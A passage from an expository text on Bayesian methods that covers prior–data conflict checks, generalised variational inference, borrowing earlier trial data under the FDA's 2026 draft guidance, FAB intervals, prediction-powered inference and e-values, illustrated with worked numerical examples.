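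At x = 3, the running example gives an estimate of 0.60. Doubling the strength of the prior lowers it to 0.33, and doubling the strength of the likelihood raises it to 1.00. These shifts are large relative to the posterior standard deviation of 0.45. Kallioinen and colleagues read sensitivity to both the prior and the likelihood as a sign of conflict between the two. Sensitivity to the prior alone suggests the data contain little information about the parameter. Their sensitivity measure has a threshold of 0.05, which for a standard normal posterior corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when the strength of the prior or likelihood changes by a factor of two.

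They tried this on a regression that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, height and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient the same N(0, 1) prior, but wrist size varies far less between people than abdomen size does, so its coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect. The sensitivity measure for the wrist coefficient was 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. After they rescaled the priors to match how much each measurement varies, the coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86. The first estimate looked reasonable, so they would not have caught the problem by reading the estimates.

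### Does revising the prior use the data twice?

A prior is supposed to describe what the analyst believed before seeing the data. An analyst who checks the prior against the data, replaces it and then updates on the same data has used those data twice, first to choose the new prior and then to update it. The final interval does not account for this and can be too narrow.

How serious the problem is depends on why the prior was revised. In the body-fat example, the original prior was on the wrong scale for the wrist measurement. Kallioinen and colleagues had meant it to be weak, but the check showed that it was not. They write that if it had expressed real knowledge, changing it might have been wrong. They also warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop, because the analyst then ends up with whatever prior agrees with the data.

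Even a single, planned revision reduces average accuracy when the prior is right. Suppose an analyst uses the N(0, 0.5²) prior unless the p-value is below 0.05, in which case they report the raw measurement. If the prior is right, they still abandon it 5% of the time, exactly when noise has made the measurement extreme. These false alarms raise the average risk from 0.20 to about 0.42, whereas the mixture adds only 0.02. If the prior is right and the measurement is 2.5, the usual 95% interval around the raw measurement contains the truth only 46% of the time. However, the worst-case risk is about 2.4, lower than the mixture's 3.4.

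Fúquene and colleagues prefer to allow for conflict with the data in advance by giving the prior heavy tails. Mixing the prior with a fallback can serve the same purpose. Updating by Bayes' theorem then discounts the prior when the data conflict with it, and the analyst uses the data only once, provided any fallback is also fixed in advance. Weru and colleagues consider centring the fallback on the observed mean, which again uses the data twice, though in a milder form.

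A robust prior can automatically lose influence when the data disagree with it, but checking for conflict is still useful because that loss of influence doesn't show whether the prior was badly scaled or Venezuelan children differ from Finnish ones. A sensible compromise is to choose a robust prior before the data arrive, run the check anyway, and report the results under both the old and the new prior if the check leads to a change.

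### Changing the updating rule

None of these methods helps if the prior gives zero probability to the region that contains the true value, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Power-scaling doesn't help either, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

A more radical option is to change the rule that combines prior and data. Bayes' theorem is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all probability distributions Q for the unknown quantity, the posterior is the one that minimises

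(average of −log likelihood under Q) + (divergence of Q from the prior)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a region where the prior gives none, so no amount of data can justify going there. Generalised variational inference allows other ways of measuring fit and other divergences. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, study what happens when the divergence has an upper limit M. One example is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is never more than 1.

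The penalty for departing from the prior is now at most M, while the total loss from fitting the data badly grows with the number of observations n. The chosen distribution's average loss per observation therefore exceeds the lowest possible value by at most M/n (in the simplest version, with both terms weighted equally). Under further conditions on the loss, Mildner and colleagues prove that this distribution concentrates on the best-fitting values at a rate just slower than 1/n, whatever the prior.

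They apply this to a famous example by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which the analyst estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With a natural-looking prior and certain true shapes, the ordinary posterior swings forever between two wrong values, one on each side of the centre, however much data arrives. With a bounded divergence, the new rule converges to the true centre.

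For a normal mean with the total variation distance, the bound keeps the estimate within √2 (about 1.4) standard errors of the data average, even if the prior rules out the truth. This cap is similar to the one in limited translation, and the choice of divergence determines it.

However, the new posterior can be a poor guide to uncertainty. Under total variation, the best solution leaves the prior unchanged within 1.4 standard errors of the data average and moves all the remaining probability onto the average. In the running example, a measurement of 3 would put 99.9% of the posterior probability on exactly 3, although the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying the distance by a constant times √n to prevent "over-concentration around the data" when the prior is not badly wrong. Their theorems still hold with that change, but they concern where the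 posterior ends up as data accumulate and do not guarantee that its intervals contain the truth at the stated rate in a sample of ordinary size.

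## Borrowing from earlier studies in clinical trials

The methods described so far aim at accurate estimates. A clinical trial also has to end in a decision about whether a treatment works, so regulators usually judge it by its type I error rate, the probability of declaring an effect when there is none, and its power, the probability of declaring an effect when there is one of a given size. Borrowing, or using data from earlier or related studies to form the prior, changes both.

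Researchers borrow data mostly because they cannot recruit enough patients for a trial to give a firm answer alone. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) describes a cancer trial in adults whose tumours share a particular molecular profile. Too few children have such tumours for a separate trial, so the trial team planned to add a small group of children and supplement the children's results with the adults'. Borrowing can also spare patients from assignment to a control group, and it saves companies time and money.

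Borrowing is a bet that the earlier patients resemble the new ones. Children may respond differently from adults, and the standard of care may have changed since the earlier trial. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* points out that results for a medical device can also shift between generations of the device, or with the training of the physicians who use it.

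The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already accepted such bets. Its draft guidance for companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the example of Rebyota, a transplant of gut bacteria that prevents repeat infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. The main analysis of Rebyota's final-stage randomised, placebo-controlled trial included the data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. That analysis supported Rebyota's effectiveness, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. This borrowing was fairly safe because both trials tested the same product for the same purpose and each had its own placebo group. The FDA also accepted borrowing data from adults in supporting analyses of two diabetes drugs for children, after its reviewers concluded that type 2 diabetes works similarly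 in both age groups, although it progresses differently.

### What borrowing does to the error rates

Suppose an earlier trial gives the prior N(2, 1) for a drug's effect, and a new trial will produce an estimate x with a standard error of 1. The new trial succeeds if the posterior probability of a positive effect is above 0.975. Without borrowing (with a flat prior), x must be above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

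With the prior, the posterior mean is (2 + x)/2 and the posterior standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71. The trial succeeds if the mean is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations above zero:

(2 + x)/2 > 1.96 × 0.71, which gives x > 0.77

The lower threshold raises power from about 52% to 89% if the true effect is 2, but it also raises the type I error rate from 2.5% to about 22% if the drug does nothing.

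The prior in this example gives a positive effect a probability of 97.7%, so it meets the success criterion before the new trial has enrolled anyone. The FDA warns that if a company used adult results at full weight in a trial in children, the adult data alone would already satisfy the usual criteria and would often overwhelm the children's data. The FDA considers it more reasonable to use a wider prior centred on a benefit like the one in adults.

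### Ways to discount the earlier data

A power prior widens the prior by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power δ between 0 and 1:

p(θ | earlier data) ∝ (initial prior) × (likelihood of the earlier data)^δ

This is the same operation as power-scaling, but the analyst uses it to build the prior rather than test it. With δ = ½, each earlier patient counts as half a patient, and the prior in the example becomes N(2, 2), with twice the variance. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues apply the method to a planned trial in 40 children, after 12 of 40 adults responded to the drug. At half weight, the adult data give a beta prior with parameters 6.5 and 14.5 and an effective sample size of 21 patients, about half the size of the new trial.

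A fixed δ borrows the same amount even if the new results look nothing like the old ones. Analysts can instead estimate δ from how well the two datasets agree. In the example with children, one such method gives the adult data full weight if between 9 and 16 of the 40 children respond, and less weight otherwise.

A commensurate prior assumes that the new effect comes from a normal distribution centred on the old effect, with standard deviation τ. If the analyst fixes τ, the prior in the example becomes N(2, 1 + τ²), so τ = 1 gives the same prior as δ = ½. Usually the analyst puts a prior on τ instead, so a large difference between the studies makes a large τ more plausible and reduces the borrowing. But two studies provide only one difference from which to estimate τ, so the prior on τ matters a great deal. According to the FDA, one of the main difficulties with this approach is choosing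 how quickly the borrowing should decrease as the difference grows.

If there are several earlier trials, a hierarchical model can estimate how much true effects vary between them and predict the effect in the next one. The width of this prediction, called the meta-analytic-predictive prior, depends on the variation between trials as well as on the amount of data. Suppose ten earlier trials and the new one each have a standard error of 1, and true effects vary between trials with a known standard deviation of 0.5. The prediction then has a variance of 0.25 + 1.25/10 = 0.375, so the ten trials carry as much information as 2.7 trials the size of the new one. More earlier trials cannot reduce the variance below 0.25, so they can never carry more information than four such trials.

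The robust version adds a much wider fallback, as in the mixture priors described earlier. The FDA suggests interpreting the starting weight of the informative part as the probability that the earlier evidence applies to the new patients. This interpretation helps in discussions with doctors, but it no longer holds if the fallback is extremely wide.

### Why strict error control removes the gain

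If a regulator insisted on a type I error rate of 2.5% despite the borrowing, the required posterior probability in the example would have to rise from 97.5% to 99.74%. The threshold for x would then return to 1.96 and power to 52%, so the trial would gain nothing from the earlier data.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues prove that this is typical. The earlier results are already fixed when the new trial begins, so any rule that uses them is equivalent to a list of new results that count as success. Such a rule is therefore a test of the new data. Many standard problems, including this one, have a uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power against every positive effect among all tests with the same type I error rate. A rule that borrows cannot have more power than that test at the same error rate.

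This limit also applies to methods that borrow only when the old and new results agree, because a drug with no effect sometimes produces a promising result by chance, and such a result agrees with the optimistic prior. The table shows how several methods perform in the example. The mixture gives equal weight to N(2, 1) and a fallback of N(0, 10²).

| Prior | Success if x is above | Type I error rate | Power if the effect is 2 |
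|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Power prior, δ = ¼ | 1.69 | 4.5% | 62% |
| Power prior, δ = ½ | 1.40 | 8% | 73% |
| Robust mixture | 1.23 | 11% | 78% |
| Full borrowing | 0.77 | 22% | 89% |

The design in each row is equivalent to an ordinary test with a less strict significance threshold. An analyst who ignored the earlier trial and accepted a type I error rate of 11% would have the same 78% power as the robust mixture. *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo, 2023) therefore recommends comparing a design that borrows with an ordinary test set to the same type I error rate. Comparing the borrowing design with a 2.5% test makes it look more powerful than it is.

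The same limit applies to the trial in 40 children, where success requires a 95% posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 20%. Without borrowing, this takes at least 13 responders. The half-weight power prior reduces the minimum to 12, and estimating δ from the data reduces it to 11. If the true response rate is 20%, the chance of success is 4.3% without borrowing, 8.8% with the half-weight prior and 16% with δ estimated. If the true rate is 30%, as observed in the adults, these chances are 42%, 56% and 69%. To keep the type I error rate below 5%, every method must require 13 responders.

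Adjusting a borrowing method to meet an error limit can reduce power, not just fail to increase it. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed this with a rule that nobody would use in practice. It borrows from 100 adults, 30 of whom responded, only if the response rate in the children is exactly the same. Keeping its type I error rate below 5% means counting 12 responders among the children as a success, 13 to 15 as a failure, and 16 or more as a success again.

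The proof requires a uniformly most powerful test, or at least one that is most powerful among tests that are more likely to reject a false null hypothesis than a true one. No such test exists for basket trials, which test one drug in several diseases at once. According to *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026), every test must divide its power among the many combinations of diseases in which the drug might work. Borrowing between diseases can concentrate power on the plausible combinations, such as the drug working in every disease. But most borrowing methods do not control type I error by design, and a standard procedure for multiple tests may be better where strict control is required.

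### The Bayesian reply

The type I error rate of 22% applies only if the drug has no effect, and the earlier trial is evidence against that. The prior puts the probability of an effect of zero or less at 2.3%. If the prior is right about how often such drugs work, about 0.4% of successful trials with full borrowing involve a useless or harmful drug, and 17% of all trials miss a drug that works. Without borrowing, these figures are about 0.06% and 47%.

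The two sides are partly talking about different probabilities. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* distinguishes the type I error rate, which is the chance of a positive result when a drug has no effect, from the chance that a drug has no effect when its trial result is positive. A doctor reading about a successful trial would want to know the second probability, which depends on what share of the drugs being tested work.

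Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, argues that the highest type I error rates occur only for values that the borrowed data already make unlikely. Viele works for Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, but the point is correct whenever the earlier data are relevant. *Bayesian methods* made a similar argument in advance for TIGRIS, a trial of a sepsis treatment called PMX. It acknowledged that the trial's prior, which came from an earlier trial called EUPHRATES, would push the type I error rate above 5%. It argued that a stricter threshold would cancel the power gained from the prior, so objecting to the higher error rate amounts to objecting to the use of any favourable prior.

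That is a fair description of the disagreement, but a sceptical regulator still has to decide whether to accept a favourable prior. Companies choose which drugs to take into a large trial partly because the drugs' earlier results looked good. Some of those results will have been lucky, and a prior that uses them without adjustment is then centred too high.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to use earlier information has to give up strict type I error control. They don't conclude that trials should stop borrowing, and they see the main question as whether the earlier information can be trusted.

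### Borrowing only the control group

Many trials borrow data only from control patients, who received a placebo or the standard treatment. The error rates then depend on how the new controls compare with the old ones. If the new controls do better, the old data pull down the estimate for the control group, and a useless drug looks effective. If they do worse, an effective drug can look useless.

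Suppose each arm of a new trial has 15 patients whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and higher values are better. An ordinary test at the 2.5% level has 78% power to detect an improvement of 1. The next table shows the results with 15 earlier controls added at full weight.

| New controls' true average, relative to the earlier controls | Type I error rate | Power for an improvement of 1 |
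|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 0.5 lower | 0.1% | 67% |
| The same | 1.6% | 91% |
| 0.5 higher | 10% | 99% |
| 1 higher | 34% | over 99% |

If the difference is between about −0.3 and +0.1, borrowing lowers both error rates. Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, calls this range the "sweet spot". This result does not contradict the proof, which concerns the worst case over all possible differences. Nobody knows the true difference in advance.

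With borrowing at a fixed weight, the type I error rate approaches 100% as the new controls improve. Adaptive borrowing limits this rate. In Kopp-Schneider's example, which also has 78% power without borrowing, the rate peaks at 4.7%. But an ordinary test with a 4.7% type I error rate would have 86% power, and borrowing typically has slightly less power than an ordinary test with the same worst-case type I error rate. Borrowing offers a gain only to someone willing to assume that the old and new controls are similar.

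Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, limit the type I error rate directly. They work out which ordinary test would give the same decision as the prior at the observed control average. If that test's significance level is above a chosen ceiling, they use the ceiling instead, so the type I error rate never exceeds it. A floor on the significance level limits the loss of power in the same way. In a second version, the analysis gradually returns to no borrowing as the gap between old and new controls widens.

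Their ceiling plays the same role as the cap in limited translation, and it also has a drawback. It has to be above the usual 2.5%, because a ceiling at 2.5% would make the test at least as strict as the ordinary one in every case and reduce its power. A company and a regulator therefore still have to agree on how much extra error the earlier controls justify, but this is a number that both understand.

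### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA published its draft in January 2026, partly to meet a commitment to the drug industry under the user-fee law. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented Bayesian methods as a way to make drug development cheaper and faster. The draft covers trials meant to show that drugs and biological products are effective and safe.

The most important change concerns the success criterion. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

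Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and c is the required posterior probability. The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c. A company can set them so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%, which suits trials that use Bayesian methods for complicated designs without borrowing. If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, the company and the FDA can instead interpret the posterior probability directly and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. They can also weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

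According to *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022), the FDA's 2010 guidance on medical devices already allowed some inflation of the type I error rate when there was good reason to trust the external data. Viele writes that sponsors have usually negotiated with the FDA over how much inflation is allowed. Under the new draft, the discussion can focus on the prior itself.

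The company has to specify the prior in the protocol and justify it, including why it needs to borrow. It should define which sources qualify before searching for them, and show that it did not pick the most favourable studies. The FDA adds that it can help to settle the details of the borrowing before anyone has seen the results of the trials it will draw on.

The company also has to plan for prior–data conflict by simulating the trial under a wide range of true effects, including no effect in the new patients. It should report the prior's effective sample size across all plausible outcomes, because under adaptive borrowing it depends on the results. After the trial, it should repeat the analysis with different amounts of borrowing. In the running example, a result of x = 1.2 gives a 98.8% probability of benefit with full borrowing, 96.4% with δ = ½ and 88.5% with no borrowing. Reporting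 all three figures lets readers see that the success depends on the earlier trial.

The FDA distinguishes between two uses of a prior. The company will combine the analysis prior with the trial's data. It uses the design prior to simulate the trial in advance. The design prior describes how true effects might be distributed, and it can be more pessimistic than the analysis prior. The 0.4% figure above used N(2, 1) for both. A sceptic might choose a design prior under which half of such drugs do nothing and the rest have an effect of 2. About 20% of successes would then be false with full borrowing, compared with 5% without it. To keep false successes below 2.5% with full borrowing, no more than about 9% of the drugs could be ineffective. Running the same analysis under several design priors shows how much the trial relies on optimistic assumptions about the drug's effect.

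The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows, for two reasons. First, the FDA considers it inconsistent to judge a prior that favors a benefit by what happens when there is none. Second, it argues that adaptive methods borrow little when the new results are close to zero, which limits how much the error rate rises. The second reason is weaker, since the robust mixture in the table still had a type I error rate of 11%. The first applies only to the extent that the prior's confidence is justified, which is presumably why the FDA still wants simulations in which the treatment has no effect.

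### Reactions and current status

In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support the FDA's new position on type I error, which they call "a major break from the past". They argue that when there is substantial prior information, it may already conflict with the assumption of no effect, so the error rate under that assumption is no longer a meaningful measure of the design. Like the FDA, they would keep type I error control for noninformative priors. They also think Bayesian methods should be available for all trials, not mainly for those in children and rare diseases.

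Their main worry is that companies could bring in optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They propose requiring that the prior be clearly stated and that readers and reviewers be able to assess its influence on the result. Companies and the FDA should also agree on the success criteria in advance. Gelman and colleagues add that the model for the data needs as much scrutiny as the prior, and that either may need revision once the data arrive. In a trial that decides whether a drug reaches the market, allowing such revision is hard to reconcile with fixing the prior in advance, and a company with disappointing results would have an obvious motive to revise.

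The two rules make a favourable prior visible, but an approval can still depend on it. Gelman and colleagues answer the broader objection that priors are subjective by arguing that the FDA already relies on informal judgement. They cite a survey of 912 applications which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and they expect explicit priors to make its decisions more consistent.

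The biostatistician Scott Evans and his co-authors disagreed in the same journal. According to Al-Faruque's (2026) summary in *This Week at FDA*, they reject the idea that the draft modernises statistics and argue that wider use of Bayesian methods could undermine the replicability and integrity of trial results. The calculations above support part of that concern. A fixed type I error rate protects patients even if everyone involved is too optimistic about the drug, and borrowing gives up some of that protection.

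Companies mostly welcomed the draft but objected to the work it would require. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that the drug-industry group PhRMA fears the demands for justification could discourage the use of even noninformative priors. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization wants the FDA to spell out when it expects type I error control and when it will accept something else. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the FDA not to treat children as a single group, because adult data may be much more informative about a 15-year-old than about a toddler.

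Viele makes a more practical criticism, that the draft doesn't say how a company and the FDA should agree on a prior. Experts differ, so two companies with similar evidence might face different demands, and a new reviewer might reject a prior that a predecessor had accepted. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, questions the part of the draft that keeps the older approach, because it is unclear exactly what happens to a Bayesian decision rule when a company adjusts it to meet a type I error limit. For simple trials, Kopp-Schneider's proof shows that the rule turns back into the ordinary test.

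The FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026 so that it could consider them before starting on the final version. Calderazzo and colleagues still call the document a draft in a version of their paper dated July 2026. The draft binds neither the FDA nor companies, and even a final version would only be a recommendation. In a separate consultation, the FDA asked for comments on the statistics of rare-disease trials. According to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*, respondents favoured flexibility, and a few asked the agency to reconsider its focus on randomised trials.

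## Using a prior to gain precision without giving up error guarantees

Borrowing from earlier trials cannot raise power at a fixed type I error rate when one test is the most powerful against every alternative. No such test exists for checking whether θ equals a particular value, because θ could lie on either side of that value, and a test with more power on one side has less on the other. An analyst can therefore use a prior to choose among tests with the same error rate. A wrong prior makes the answer less precise but doesn't change the error rate.

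### Pratt's interval

A 95% confidence interval contains every candidate value that a 5% test fails to reject. With one measurement y and a noise standard deviation of 1, the standard test rejects a candidate θ if y is more than 1.96 below or above it. This splits the 5% error probability equally between the two tails, but any other split is just as valid, and the analyst can even use a different split for each candidate. Coverage stays at 95% because it depends only on the test of the true value, and that test rejects it 5% of the time.

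In 1963 John Pratt worked out which divisions give the shortest interval on average under a normal prior. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, call this kind of interval "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB. An interval's average width equals the probability of keeping a candidate, added up over all candidates. To minimise it, each test should reject as often as possible when the measurement comes from the prior predictive distribution. If the test rejects θ when y is more than u below it or more than v above it, Pratt's rule for the prior N(μ, τ²) is

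v − u = 2(θ − μ)/τ²

where u and v also have to make the total error probability 5%.

In the running example, with μ = 0 and τ = 0.5, the difference v − u is 8θ. For the candidate θ = 1, this gives u = 1.64 and v = 9.64. If the prior is right, the truth is probably below 1, so the procedure assigns nearly all of the 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 1 to low measurements. A measurement of 0 gives an interval from −1.64 to 1.64, 16% shorter than the standard one.

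The next table shows the average width for different true values. Coverage is 95% in every row.

| Distance from the prior's centre to the truth | Average width of Pratt's interval | Compared with the standard width of 3.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 15% shorter |
| 1 | 3.44 | 12% shorter |
| 2 | 3.84 | 2% shorter |
| 3 | 4.54 | 16% longer |
| 5 | 6.27 | 60% longer |
| 10 | 10.72 | 173% longer |

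The gain is small compared with what the same prior does for an ordinary posterior interval, which is only 1.75 wide but can miss the truth almost every time. Pratt's interval averages 3.36 if the prior is right. A stronger prior would hardly help, because at any single true value, no interval with exact 95% coverage can be more than 15% shorter on average than the standard one. This limit exists because even a test that puts all its error in one tail has to keep candidates up to 1.64 from the measurement. The prior matters more at lower confidence levels. For a 50% interval, Yu and Hoff find that the same prior reduces the average width by 40% when the true value is at the prior's centre.

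The loss, however, has no limit, and the procedure can produce intervals that look absurd. If the measurement is 10, Pratt's interval runs from 0.93 to 11.64. It includes 1, which is nine standard errors below the measurement, because the test of that value rejects it almost only when the measurement is low. Nobody who saw a measurement of 10 would consider 1 plausible. The procedure still covers the truth 95% of the time, but that doesn't guarantee that each interval is a sensible summary of the data.

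### Shorter intervals for Minnesota's counties

Yu and Hoff write that few people have adopted Pratt's interval, possibly because it needs a known noise level and a prior. For problems with many similar groups, they estimate the noise level from the data and each group's prior from all the other groups. A group's own measurements must not influence its prior, because the prior determines how the 5% is divided, and the test of each candidate value has the right error rate only if that division is independent of the data being tested.

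One application used radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, some of which had only one or two homes in the sample. The method gave a shorter interval than the standard method in 77 of the 82 counties with more than one home, and the standard intervals were 30% longer on average. This gain is larger than would be possible if the noise level were known, because putting most of the error in one tail helps more when samples are very small. With two homes, the standard interval extends 12.7 standard errors each way, while a one-sided test at the same error rate needs only 6.3.

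Yu and Hoff then simulated 10,000 datasets, treating the observed county averages as the truth. The average width was 2.28 for the standard intervals, 1.60 for the FAB intervals and 1.61 for ordinary empirical Bayes intervals. Coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties, while the FAB method is designed to give 95% in every county. This makes the FAB intervals clearly better for a health department that has to decide about individual counties. The five counties with longer FAB intervals had moderate to large samples and averages some way from the rest, so using the prior may still widen the interval for a county with unusually high radon.

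Hoff and Yu (2017) extend the method to regression in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for linear regression coefficients*. They split the data mathematically into independent parts, estimate the prior for a coefficient from one part and use the others to construct the interval. Coverage stays exact even if the coefficients do not resemble draws from a normal distribution, provided the errors are normal.

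### A prior on the errors of a prediction model

Researchers sometimes have a few reliable measurements and a large number of predictions from a machine-learning model. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the reliable measurements to estimate the average error of the predictions and then corrects for it. Standard PPI makes no assumption about how good the model is. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, add a prior that expects the average error to be close to zero. To estimate a mean, their method takes four steps:

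1. Average the predictions over the many cases that have no reliable measurement.
2. On the cases that do have one, calculate the average difference between prediction and measurement, and its standard error.
3. Give the true average error a horseshoe prior centred on zero, with a scale equal to that standard error. Use the posterior mean as the estimate of the error and a FAB interval for its uncertainty.
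4. Subtract the estimated error, and the interval around it, from the average prediction.

If the average prediction is itself uncertain, the analyst divides the permitted error rate between the two averages and adds their margins.

Suppose a model predicts that 30% of a forest has been cleared, but its predictions on the checked plots are 2 percentage points too high, with a standard error of 3. Standard PPI subtracts the full 2 points and gives 28%. The horseshoe prior shrinks the correction to 0.7 points, so FAB-PPI gives 29.3%. If the predictions were 20 points too high, standard PPI would give 10% and FAB-PPI 10.9%. The prior has the most influence when the apparent error could easily be due to chance.

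Cortinovis and Caron tested this on 1,596 plots of Amazon rainforest that people had inspected on the ground. They pretended that only some of the inspections were available and estimated the share of plots lost to deforestation. Over 1,000 repetitions, FAB-PPI had smaller errors and shorter 90% intervals than standard PPI or estimates from the available inspections alone, with similar coverage. A normal prior did about equally well here because the predictions were good.

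FAB-PPI with the horseshoe prior matched standard PPI in estimating the median activity of 61,150 gene sequences from heavily biased predictions. With the normal prior, it had much larger errors and wider intervals than either standard PPI or the measurements alone. When the estimated bias is far from zero, the horseshoe's heavy tails cause FAB-PPI to split the error probability equally again, which restores the standard interval.

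With a normal prior, the interval can fail to shrink to a point even with unlimited data. In Cortinovis and Caron's version, the prior's standard deviation equals the standard error, so the prior narrows as the data accumulate. If the true average error is Δ, the interval for it keeps its coverage but approaches the range from Δ/3 to Δ, which is two-thirds as wide as the error.

The horseshoe can also worsen the result when the bias is moderate. In a regression of income on age and sex, FAB-PPI did worse than the alternatives for the age coefficient when there were few reliable measurements. It caught up once there were enough to make the bias obvious. As with the mixture priors earlier, the harmful errors are those too small to detect from the data.

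### Splitting the stake

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis as the payoff of a bet. The bet costs one unit, never pays less than zero, and pays at most one unit on average if the hypothesis is true. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, defines it as a nonnegative function S of the data with

E[S] ≤ 1 under the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that S reaches 20 is at most 1/20, since otherwise the average payoff would exceed one. Rejecting the hypothesis when S is at least 20 therefore keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%. The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, p₁(y)/p₀(y), where p₀ is the distribution of the data under the hypothesis and p₁ is its distribution under an alternative. The ratio's average under p₀ is the total probability of p₁, which is one.

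A bettor with several alternatives in mind can divide the stake among them. Let wₖ be the share placed on alternative k, with the shares adding up to one, and let Sₖ be the payoff per unit of that bet. The final capital is

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … ≥ wₖSₖ for every k

The inequality holds because no bet can pay less than zero. If alternative k is true, a bettor who divides the stake ends up with at least wₖ times the capital that staking everything on k would have produced. If the original hypothesis is true, the average final capital is still at most one, however the stake is divided.

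The shares are a prior over the alternatives, like the gamblers' starting money in the betting pool that illustrated Bayes' theorem. But the error guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, as long as it was chosen in advance.

Suppose a treatment may raise the activity of one of ten genes by half a standard deviation. The null hypothesis is that it affects none of them. A researcher with no favourite gives each gene a prior probability of 0.1, while one with a strong hunch gives a single gene 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The last column shows roughly how many patients it takes for the bet on the right gene to return 20 units, based on the bet's average growth rate.

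| Share on the gene that responds | Largest cost of splitting | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the researcher already knows the gene) | none | 24 |
| 0.91 (strong prior, right) | factor of 1.1 | 25 |
| 0.1 (equal shares) | factor of 10 | 42 |
| 0.01 (strong prior, wrong) | factor of 100 | 61 |

If the hunch about the favoured gene is wrong, the study needs about 36 more patients than if it is right. The penalty is a single factor, so it matters less in a longer study. Equal shares have the smallest worst-case penalty, but the strong prior needs fewer patients on average if the favoured gene is the right one more than about 51% of the time. A researcher can also average the two sets of shares, which limits the penalty to at most a factor of 2 if the hunch is right and 18 if it is wrong.

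Unlike p-values, e-values from successive studies can be multiplied, even if earlier results influenced the decision to run another. In betting terms, this means staking the final capital from one study on the next.

### Intervals from bets

To get an interval from e-values, the analyst bets against every candidate θ and keeps those whose payoff stays below 20. The analyst can use a prior on θ to choose the bets. The payoff against θ is then the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by the probability of the data under θ. The next table compares the interval widths for the running example.

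| Measurement | Posterior interval | Pratt's interval | E-value interval | Standard interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 3.9 |

Even when the measurement is at the centre of the prior, the e-value interval is 27% wider than the standard one, but its coverage holds at all sample sizes at once. A researcher can therefore check the data after every observation and stop at any time. The standard interval and Pratt's interval lose their coverage under such monitoring, but they are better choices when the data will be analysed only once, at a planned sample size.

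*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) builds intervals of this kind for regressions with grouped observations. A normal prior on the effects determines the bets, and the guarantee holds approximately when there are many groups. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines e-values with machine-learning predictions and shows that the resulting intervals also stay valid under continuous monitoring.

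### The e-posterior

People often want a decision rather than an interval, and they may not know the stakes until they have seen the results. Grünwald describes a health agency testing a vaccine. It can do nothing or vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, the three programmes bring losses of 20, 100 and 500, and the agency wants an average loss of at most 1 in that case. If it chooses the most drastic programme for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1, its average loss is 2.6. If it uses 1/S instead of the p-value, the average stays within the limit, even if someone adds programmes or changes the losses after seeing the data.

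Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, extends this from a single hypothesis to all values of θ. The e-posterior is the reciprocal of the payoff against each value:

P̄(θ | y) = 1/S_θ(y)

The analyst then calculates a bound on the loss from an action a by taking the worst case over θ, with the e-posterior as the weight:

R̄(y, a) = largest value of P̄(θ | y) × L(θ, a)

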